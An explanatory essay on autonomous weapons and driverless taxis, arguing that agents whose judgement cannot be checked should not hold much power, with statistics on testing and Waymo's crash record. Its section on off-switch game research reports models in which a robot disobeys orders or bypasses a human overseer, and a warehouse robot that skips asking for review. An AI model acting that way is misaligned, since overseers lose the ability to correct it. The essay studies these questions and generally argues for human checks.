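# Fast autonomous weapons and vehicles, and the principle that no unchecked agent should hold too much power

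## What does it mean for a fast machine to hold unchecked power?

Autonomous weapons and driverless vehicles choose their own actions within limits people set, and carry them out without waiting for human approval. Many act faster than a person can follow. An old argument holds that no agent should have much power if nobody can check its judgement, and it seems to apply directly to these machines. Two that are already in service illustrate the argument's terms.

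The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships use against missiles that have got past every other defence. Once the crew has switched it to automatic, it searches, tracks and fires by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed the target, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021). It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft, and the Navy installed the first one in 1980. People are left out because they would be too slow. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes such guns as built to respond faster than humans can react. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx on a cruise missile about a mile away, as Lendon reported for CNN in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers a mile in five or six seconds.

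The other machine is a taxi driven by software. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs about 3,000 of them in American cities. About 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), or roughly one for every 43 cars. They give advice when a car encounters a confusing situation, but they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", the company said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). One team in the United States can move a car, but only if it has already stopped.

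### Agent, power and check

An agent is anything that chooses one action over others, whether or not it has a mind or feelings. People, armies, companies, the Phalanx and the software in a Waymo are all agents.

Power is how much harm or change an agent can cause before anyone else can stop it or reverse what it did. It depends on how much the agent can do per second and how many seconds pass before somebody steps in. At its full rate of fire, a Phalanx would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds. It can do a lot of harm in that time, but the size of the magazine limits the total. A slow machine that nobody looks at for a month may hold more power than a fast one with a guard beside it. Power also depends on whether the effects can be reversed. A taxi that takes a wrong turning has done almost no harm because it can correct the mistake at the next turning, but nobody can undo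 a collision with a pedestrian.

A check is a person, device or institution that can detect a bad decision and block, stop or undo it, and whose errors are at least partly independent of the decider's. A second computer running the same program on the same radar data will catch a broken circuit, but it won't catch a badly chosen target because it will make the same choice.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted as a check on Waymo in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo said the construction-zone entries involved no injuries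 or collisions. The department took days to act and could not intervene while a car was moving. A patrol officer did, swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

An agent is unchecked if no check on its decisions works in practice, even if one exists formally. A supervisor with a stop button does not check a decision if they see the problem too late to intervene. An agent can therefore be checked on some decisions but not others. For example, the state of California decides whether Waymo may use freeways, but nobody outside the car checks a particular swerve.

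A machine can hold unchecked power and still decide well. The Gravely's gun did what the crew needed, and Waymo claims its vehicles have 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven ones, a figure Potter also cites. The worry is about the times when the machine is wrong.

### Where the person stands

Autonomy is the range of actions that a machine can choose, and that its owners let it choose, without asking anyone. Engineers and soldiers usually describe it by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts:

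- Human in the loop: a person must approve each action before it happens.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it.
- Human out of the loop: nobody can intervene once the machine has started.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields that give the person different jobs. In aviation, the person is there to prevent accidental harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises grave actions, and in machine learning, the person's corrections become training material. The paper also warns that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight.

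Much of the debate about autonomous weapons uses the US military's terms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from an operator once someone has switched it on. Anews, a Turkish news channel, explained in November 2026 that the person who switches on such a weapon may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The definition includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

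The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons as having a human on the loop, and fully autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop. It adds that no agreed international definition exists.

The mapping is rough because the semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target that a person chose but may leave that person no way to call them back. The human may therefore be in the loop only at launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive leaves it unclear whether the original approval allows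 the drones to hunt the tanks one at a time.

The human's role is also often a setting that can be changed. The American arms company Anduril makes the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission on its own. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack, according to Just Security. A change of policy could make the drone autonomous rather than semi-autonomous without any new engineering.

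A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions, which a person must approve before anything happens, whereas an autonomous weapon can act without that approval. If a program marks twelve vehicles on a map and an officer picks three, the officer has selected the targets, but if the program picks three and fires, the program has selected them. The distinction is clear in principle, but it depends on the officer actually choosing, and some analysts no longer trust it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software-run "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The official wording may also change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

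SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation in cars into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At level 1 the car handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both, while the driver watches the road the whole time. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over when it signals. A level 4 car needs nobody to take over within a set area or set conditions, and a level 5 car would drive itself anywhere a person could drive.

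A level 2 driver is clearly on the loop. Waymo's taxis are level 4, and their remote assistants fit none of the three positions well. The same is true of the remote staff for Aurora's driverless trucks. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026, and Aurora replied that its specialists provide only information and advice. The software stays in control and acts on a suggestion only when it can find a way to carry it out. This reverses the usual form of decision support, in which the machine makes suggestions and a person decides.

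### Wiener's warning

The worry about such machines predates all of them. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), argues against the comforting belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

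Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build, sooner or later. But a machine may finish its task long before anyone works out how it did it, and then criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". For example, a car may hit a wall before the driver can react and brake, even though the driver sees the wall, understands the danger and has full control of the brake.

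Learning makes the problem worse, and Wiener drew a real example from the checkers programs developed at IBM. A simple game-playing machine gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games and adjusts the weights to fit the games that ended in a win. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, a checkers machine could beat the person who had programmed it. It was still clumsy in the endgame, and checkers is a limited domain. Even so, the programmer could not foresee how the machine would play, despite having supplied the whole procedure.

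Wiener expected learning machines to end up programming "the pushing of the button" in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and its aim would be whatever the scoring rules rewarded. If those rules differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed, and its speed would leave people no chance to catch the mistake.

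The power to stop a fast machine is of little use to an operator who cannot tell when it needs stopping. In the article, Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because no signals come back from the limbs about their position. Likewise, an operator may have a perfectly good switch and still "not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

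The same holds for machines that are not quick in the everyday sense, because what matters is a machine's speed relative to how quickly people get news about it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, set to produce as much as possible, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interfere with once it has started had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He did not call for a ban. His advice is demanding, and he gave no method for following it. His evidence was also thin, consisting of a board game, some fables about wishes that go wrong, and a good deal of reasoning. Nor did he distinguish between machines that can do a little damage and machines that can do a great deal. He used the bottle factory and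 the nuclear button to illustrate the same point, even though a factory owner can start again after bankruptcy.

### How a check goes missing

Wiener's examples run together several obstacles that are worth pulling apart, because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody can understand the machine's decision. The checkers programmer could study each of the machine's moves at leisure and stop the game at any point. More time or a better way to stop the machine would not have helped much, because the programmer still couldn't tell a deep move from a blunder until the game was over.

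Sometimes a machine acts too fast for anyone to check it. A Phalanx crew knows what the gun is for and has full authority to halt it, but when a missile is five or six seconds away, they hardly have time to look at a screen, let alone question what it shows. Any check on a single burst has to be another device or a limit that people set beforehand.

Sometimes nobody has the authority to overrule the machine, meaning both the right and the means. A Waymo assistant may see the road and recognize the mistake but have no way to brake the car. The patrol officer in San Francisco had full legal permission to stop traffic, but apparently no quicker way to slow the car than to drive in front of it. The officer needed a rule or a design that provided a way to command the car, which a better sensor would not have done.

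A machine can present more than one of these obstacles at once, and removing one leaves the rest in place. If engineers slowed Wiener's war machine to one move a day, the generals would have plenty of time and full authority to stop it, but they might still be unable to tell whether its plan would win the war or only the game.

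## Why should an agent whose judgement cannot be checked not hold much power?

Whichever obstacle leaves an agent unchecked, the argument for limiting its power is the same:

1. Any agent can make mistakes or have bad aims.
2. Without a check, nobody can tell when this is happening, at least not in time to do anything about it.
3. The more power an agent has, the more harm its mistakes or bad aims can do.
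4. Some of that harm is permanent.
5. So no agent should have more power than others can check.

The premises are hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't strictly follow from them. Someone could accept all four and still think the risk of giving power to an unchecked machine is worth taking, because the machine does a lot of good and the alternatives are worse. The conclusion works better as a presumption, so that anyone who wants to give an unchecked agent more power has to show that the benefits justify the risk.

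How much checking an agent needs also depends on how much damage it can do. Nobody needs to watch a thermostat from minute to minute, because it can do so little. When a check is too weak for the power involved, people can either strengthen the check or reduce the power. An army that can't check an autonomous gun's choice of target can still limit where the gun points and how long it stays on.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call a similar idea the "capability-control gap", which is what AI systems can do minus what people and institutions can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the gap cannot be calculated. They add that a growing gap may be harmless if the safeguards had plenty of margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

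### Madison's checks

The argument has a political source and an engineering one. The best-known political version is James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution. Madison wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and that government needs controls because officials are not angels either. Elections are the main control, but Madison thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions" as well.

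The main precaution was to divide power among branches of government and give the people in each branch the means and the personal motives to resist the others. This design doesn't require anyone to identify bad officials in advance.

The separation of powers requires each branch to be independent. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and not to depend on them for their pay. If the legislature could cut a judge's salary, the judge would be independent in name only. He made an exception for appointing judges, partly because the job needs special qualifications and partly because judges with permanent posts soon stop feeling that they owe anything to whoever appointed them.

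Madison also thought the strength of a check should match the danger. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he wanted to split it into two chambers, chosen in different ways. The executive was weaker and needed some protection, but he doubted that an absolute veto was the right kind. The executive might not use it firmly enough in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. A check can therefore fail by letting bad decisions through or by blocking good ones.

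The demands for independence and proportion apply well to machines, but setting one agent's ambition against another's does not work for software, which has no career to protect.

### Being at another's mercy

Madison worried about what powerful people might do, but the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that being in someone's power is bad even if that person never uses it. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) defines freedom as not being dominated, which means not being subject to another's will, even a kind one.

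Pettit's main opponent is Isaiah Berlin, who held that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Berlin pictured the options in a free choice as open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door at will, so you can walk through whichever door you like only because the doorkeeper lets you.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* discusses at length the traditional example of a slave with a kindly master. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave who learned to keep the master in a good mood would become freer. Republicans find that absurd, and would rather reduce the master's power than make the master kinder.

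But an agent can have power over someone without dominating them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's 1996 definition, under which one agent dominates another only if it can interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only with 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses the keys. The example suggests that people can keep control of a machine they cannot interrupt, as long as they set its limits beforehand and can change them afterwards.

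*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's view to a future AI far more intelligent than people. Sparrow argues that even if the AI always acted in people's interests, they would be unfree unless they could effectively contest its decisions.

Pettit's idea of domination is harder to apply to today's machines, because he holds that only another agent's control, and not a natural obstacle, makes a choice unfree. The safety of a pedestrian in front of a driverless taxi depends on the taxi's software. But it has no wishes, so the agent that dominates the pedestrian, if any does, may be the company that can rewrite the software.

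Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that non-domination is just an obscure name for security against interference. If they are right, people would have no complaint against a machine that was certain to treat them well. The numbered argument holds either way because it depends on the risk of harm. Pettit's view matters most when a machine almost never errs, because the argument from risk is weakest then.

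### Independent safeguards

Engineers reach a similar conclusion without any theory of freedom. They assume that every component will eventually fail, so they add safeguards that still work when it does. An elevator hangs from several cables and also has a brake that grips the guide rails if the car descends too fast. The brake has its own speed sensor and works even if every cable snaps.

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 uses, and its safeguard fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 uses. But if whatever breaks the component always breaks the safeguard too, both fail once in 1,000 uses, and the safeguard adds expense and false confidence without preventing any failures.

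Checks that look separate can all depend on the same thing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) compares existing expert bodies, such as central banks, with a hypothetical superintelligent authority. Central banks face several kinds of check that work more or less independently. Rost finds that these checks would start to fail together under the superintelligent authority, because they all rely on people being able to follow what the authority is doing. Something similar could happen with much simpler machines. If the operator, the accident investigator and the regulator all rely on the machine's own log, one faulty log can mislead all three.

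### When a check is worth its cost

A check has a price, because it will sometimes block a good decision. Whether it is worth having depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of the machine's decisions that are errors.
- c is the share of those errors that the checker catches.
- f is the share of good decisions that the checker wrongly vetoes.
- L is the loss from an error that goes through.
- D is the loss from a wrong veto.

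On average, checking a decision saves p·c·L and costs (1 − p)·f·D. So checking pays when:

p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·D

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine errs once in 1,000 decisions (p = 0.001), and that the checker catches half of the errors (c = 0.5) but wrongly vetoes 2 percent of the good decisions (f = 0.02). In a million decisions, the checker catches 500 of the machine's 1,000 errors and blocks 19,980 of its 999,000 good decisions. The check therefore does more good than harm only if an error is at least about 40 times as harmful as a wrong veto.

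The break-even point moves a lot when the numbers change:

| Illustrative case | How many times D must L be? |
|---|---|
| The numbers above | 40 |
| The machine errs a tenth as often (p = 0.0001) | 400 |
| The checker catches a tenth as many errors (c = 0.05) | 400 |
| The checker makes a tenth as many wrong vetoes (f = 0.002) | 4 |

For a driverless taxi, a wrong veto usually means a needless stop, while an error might kill someone. The error is probably far more than 40 times as bad, so even a mediocre check is worth having. For a ship's Phalanx gun, an error might mean shooting down a friendly aircraft, but a wrong veto might let a missile hit the ship. If those losses are about equal, a checker that catches half the errors must wrongly veto fewer than one good decision in 2,000 to do more good than harm, so a check that would make the taxi safer could get the ship's crew killed.

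The checker's catch rate, c, depends on several abilities at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity and reaction time to deal with obstacles. Suppose a checker notices 90 percent of errors, judges 80 percent of those correctly and intervenes in time in 70 percent of the cases it judges correctly. Its catch rate is the product of these, about 50 percent. If the machine becomes so fast that the checker intervenes in time in only 1 percent of those cases, the catch rate falls below 1 percent, even though the checker notices and judges errors as well as before. An error would then have to do almost 2,800 times as much harm as a wrong veto.

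The formula omits the salaries and time that checking requires, which belong on the right-hand side. It also assumes that later gains can make up for any loss, which is reasonable for a dented bumper but not for a war. Finally, using the formula requires knowing p, and nobody can estimate how often the machine makes errors without some way to identify them.

### A thousand machines with one fault

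The formula covers a single decision, so it doesn't account for the same software controlling many machines. If 1,000 machines each have a one-in-1,000 chance of making a serious error on a given day, the fleet will average one serious error a day.

If the errors are independent, they are spread out. About 37 percent of days have none, and most other days have one or two. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million, so that would happen roughly once in 25,000 years.

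Now suppose that all the errors come from one shared fault, which has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of making all 1,000 machines fail together. The average is still one error a day, but a disaster now happens about once every three years.

People can often cope with one failure at a time. A city can tow one stalled taxi or send an ambulance to one crash, but 1,000 crashes in the same hour would overwhelm it. The average error rate of a fleet with a shared fault therefore understates its power, because the fleet can do far more harm before anyone can step in. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about institutions that rely on shared models or infrastructure, where failures may become correlated.

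The shared fault is also harder to find. The fleet with independent errors has accidents on most days, so its engineers soon learn what goes wrong. The fleet with the shared fault makes no errors on 99.9 percent of days, and has a 48 percent chance of going two years without one.

### Are people any better checked?

Nobody checks a human driver's decision to swerve, and a soldier may fire before any officer can object, so it can seem unfair to demand more of machines. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went further in an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017). He argued that people have in many ways already surrendered control to machines, for example in stock trading and power grids, because humans are too slow to supervise them. He considered this acceptable as long as the machines made the decisions people would have made with enough time and information.

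The objection is partly right. The premises apply to any agent, and Madison was writing about people. If a driverless taxi replaces a driver who made more mistakes and was just as unchecked in the moment, the lack of a check on each swerve is not a reason to bring the driver back.

A driver controls one car, and when one falls asleep, the others on the road generally stay awake. Human errors aren't fully independent, since fog or a bad order can mislead many people at once, but a thousand drivers are much less alike than a thousand copies of a program. Someone who wants to do harm on a large scale also usually needs other people's help, and some of them may refuse.

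Society also tends to add checks as a person or institution gains power. A central bank can do great damage, and voters don't approve its decisions. According to Rost, delegating power to it works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take the power back. Anyone who wants to give a machine comparable power should have to show that people can do the same with the machine.

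Yampolskiy saw a difficulty with trusting machines only as long as they decide well. People want to intervene only when a machine's decision differs from the one they would have made, and he called identifying those cases an unsolved problem.

### Does a good record earn trust?

People give more responsibility to surgeons and pilots who have done well for years, often without understanding how they make each decision. Rost explains that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports this. For Raz, an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record for themselves.

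A taxi company's crash record forms part of a check on the company, although a slow one, if outsiders can inspect the figures and a regulator can take its cars off the road. But if the company alone decides what counts as a crash, outsiders have to trust its account.

Even an accurate record covers only the conditions the machine has operated in. A taxi's record may include millions of ordinary trips, but a missile-defence gun may have faced very few real attacks. A fleet whose machines all share a fault could easily have a better record after two years than a fleet without one.

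A machine's good record can also weaken human checks on it. John Havens, who then directed an ethics programme for autonomous systems at the engineering body IEEE, told Conn that the most dangerous stage comes when people hear that a system works 99 percent of the time and they can just sit there. They lose focus and struggle to regain it when something goes wrong. So as the machine improves, each remaining error has to do more harm for checking to be worthwhile, and the checker probably catches fewer of those errors.

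A machine's record is still good evidence for giving it more of the same work under similar conditions, but it is much weaker evidence for a sudden jump in power, such as putting the same software in every car in the country at once.

### Should a worse judge overrule a better one?

One argument for letting a person overrule a machine that judges better is that judging well doesn't give anyone the right to be in charge. Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A patient, for example, has the right to refuse treatment even if the doctor knows what is best.

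Overruling the machine sometimes leads to better results, though that reply doesn't show this. In the 40-to-1 illustration, the checker is a far worse judge than the machine, wrongly rejecting one good decision in 50 and missing half of the bad ones. The check is still worthwhile if bad decisions do enough harm, because the checker catches some mistakes that the machine misses.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine should accept being overruled. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

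Let U be the action's value to the human, and let switching off be worth zero. A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. The gain from waiting, compared with the best the robot could do alone, is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

E means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

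Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will say yes with 60 percent probability, and when she does, the hotel is worth 30 to her on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

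Rob should ask even if it is 90 percent sure that Alice wants the hotel. If the possible values run from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. The advantage is only half a point, so a small loss from waiting, or a small chance of mishearing Alice, would cancel it. Neth adds that a robot might not value new information at all if its designers made it especially cautious about worst cases, because it may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it.

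The result also depends on Alice knowing what is good for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it. The less reliable the human, the more uncertain the robot has to be before it should defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

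In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses a series of orders from a human to estimate what the human wants. They write that a car should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident. They proved that if the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot with an accurate model of the human does better than one that always obeys. The worse the human's orders, the more the robot eventually gains by ignoring some of them.

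That is the objection in mathematical form, and it depends on the robot having an accurate model. When the researchers removed some of the things the human cared about from the robot's model in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant factors did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. The researchers suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while measuring how often its own estimate would have led to the same action. If its estimate often differs from the orders early on, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

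What each side knows can matter more than which side has better judgement. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that helps someone delete files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. New code crashes the old system, for a penalty of 5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a penalty of only 1. If the AI always asks before running code, the best average score is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. So an AI may be right to bypass a human even when the human is perfectly rational.

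Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. A supervisor who sees only part of what the machine sees therefore adds nothing. This result supports the objection, but it assumes that the human and the AI have the same aims and that both choose perfectly. The argument for checks starts from the possibility that these assumptions are false.

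Even a useful check does no good if the person sees no reason to use it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The grasp has a payoff of 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged, and the supervisor thinks there is a 30 percent chance of damage. The average payoff is therefore 49, so the supervisor would let the grasp go ahead even if the robot asked for a review. The robot's sensors have found a broken bracket, but asking lowers the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the supervisor's mind. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and it will probably bring the stack down. If they had agreed beforehand that a request for review means danger, the robot would have asked and the supervisor would have stopped it.

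## Can a machine's judgement be checked before it is given power?

The formula for when a check is worthwhile depends on p, the share of a machine's decisions that are errors. If engineers could show before release that p was tiny, there would be much less reason to check each decision. Engineers usually estimate p by testing, but simple statistics limit what a test can prove.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A bad machine could get through by luck, so the tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

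(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the machine fails no more than about once in 1,000 trials. "95 percent confident" means a machine with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of such 3,000-trial tests. To show that failures are ten times rarer, the tester needs ten times as many trials.

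Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND. There were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to do this.

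Even a fleet with a true death rate 80 percent below the human rate would have a 45 percent chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the distance needed to pass rises to about 435 million miles.

Passing would show only that the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing that their death rate is 20 percent lower, if it is. For a 5 percent improvement, they would have to drive 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20 percent lower injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in, but warned that these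 would still leave some uncertainty.

### Waymo's record

The statistical requirements are the same as in 2016, but the fleets are much larger. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost the distance in RAND's first calculation. The company still considers this too few miles to compare deaths in the areas where it operates, and doesn't report deaths separately.

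Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers. They had 82 percent fewer crashes causing an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 183 instead of 1,024), and 95 percent fewer causing a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo counts these crashes no matter who was at fault.

The human crash figures are estimates. Waymo started with police crash records and mileage data from the areas where its taxis run, and kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the taxis use, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because some districts are more dangerous than others. It then raised the injury figure, because the federal road safety regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, while Waymo must report all of its own.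 For both humans and taxis, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would make the taxis look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

Some of these choices are debatable, but the gap is too large for them to matter much. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 700, and the taxis would still have about 74 percent fewer. Waymo made no such correction for crashes in which an airbag went off, where the reduction is also 82 percent.

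The figure for human drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones, so it is the right comparison for deciding whether the taxis make the streets safer than they are now. It is harder to tell whether the taxis drive better than a sober, attentive person, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

Outside researchers have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, analysed about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The researchers also judged which crashes, with or without injuries, a typical driver would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of those overall, but only 35 percent fewer in San Francisco and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

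The institute can check Waymo's claims, but only with Waymo's cooperation. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates. IIHS concluded that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### What happens when the software changes?

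The 3/n rule assumes that every trial tests the same machine under the same conditions. Waymo's figures combine all versions of its software, because splitting the miles between versions would leave too few for each. Safety researchers commonly do this, and it fairly measures what the service has achieved so far. But a new version might drive differently, and it starts with no record of its own on public roads.

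Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total through March 2026 at just over 220 million miles, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles every three months. At that pace, a single software version would have to run unchanged for about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. A large increase in injuries would show up much sooner. If an update made the taxis as dangerous as human drivers, injury crashes would rise from about 3 a week to about 15, and Waymo would probably notice within a week or two. An update that made only a rare kind of fatal error more common could go unnoticed for far longer. In either case, people would already be getting hurt before Waymo could detect the problem from crash data.

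Before releasing its software, Waymo relies on simulations, other tests and a "safety case", a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Simulations can repeat a rare event thousands of times, but they cover only events that engineers have recorded or imagined.

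A new kind of road raises the same problem as new software. Waymo's statistics exclude freeways, where its cars ran into trouble in November, because the cars have driven too few miles on them. The statistics also include almost no driving in snow, and analysts cited by Quartz noted that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. The 82 percent figure, though strong evidence about taxi rides across Phoenix, is therefore weak evidence about driving on mountain highways in winter.

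### Why weapons are harder to test

A driverless taxi company in Phoenix learns something useful from every ordinary day, because tomorrow's traffic will be much like today's. An army at peace has no war to learn from, which is why Wiener expected war machines to train on war games.

Live trials of weapons are also expensive, so the number of trials, n, is often small. If a missile hits the right target in all 60 of its test firings, the 3/n rule shows only that it fails less than about 5 percent of the time. Officers can score these trials because they placed the hostile vehicles on the test range themselves, but in a war nobody may ever find out whether the people in a burned-out truck were soldiers.

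The biggest difference between testing a weapon and testing a vehicle is that a weapon has an enemy, who looks for its mistakes and tries to cause them. Suppose a drone misidentifies one scene in 10,000. Testers could run 30,000 randomly chosen scenes to show that its error rate is about that low. But an enemy who discovers that a certain pattern of camouflage netting confuses the drone can put that netting everywhere. The error rate in battle could then be close to 100 percent, even though the test result was correct. Because every copy of the drone has the same software, the trick works on all of them.

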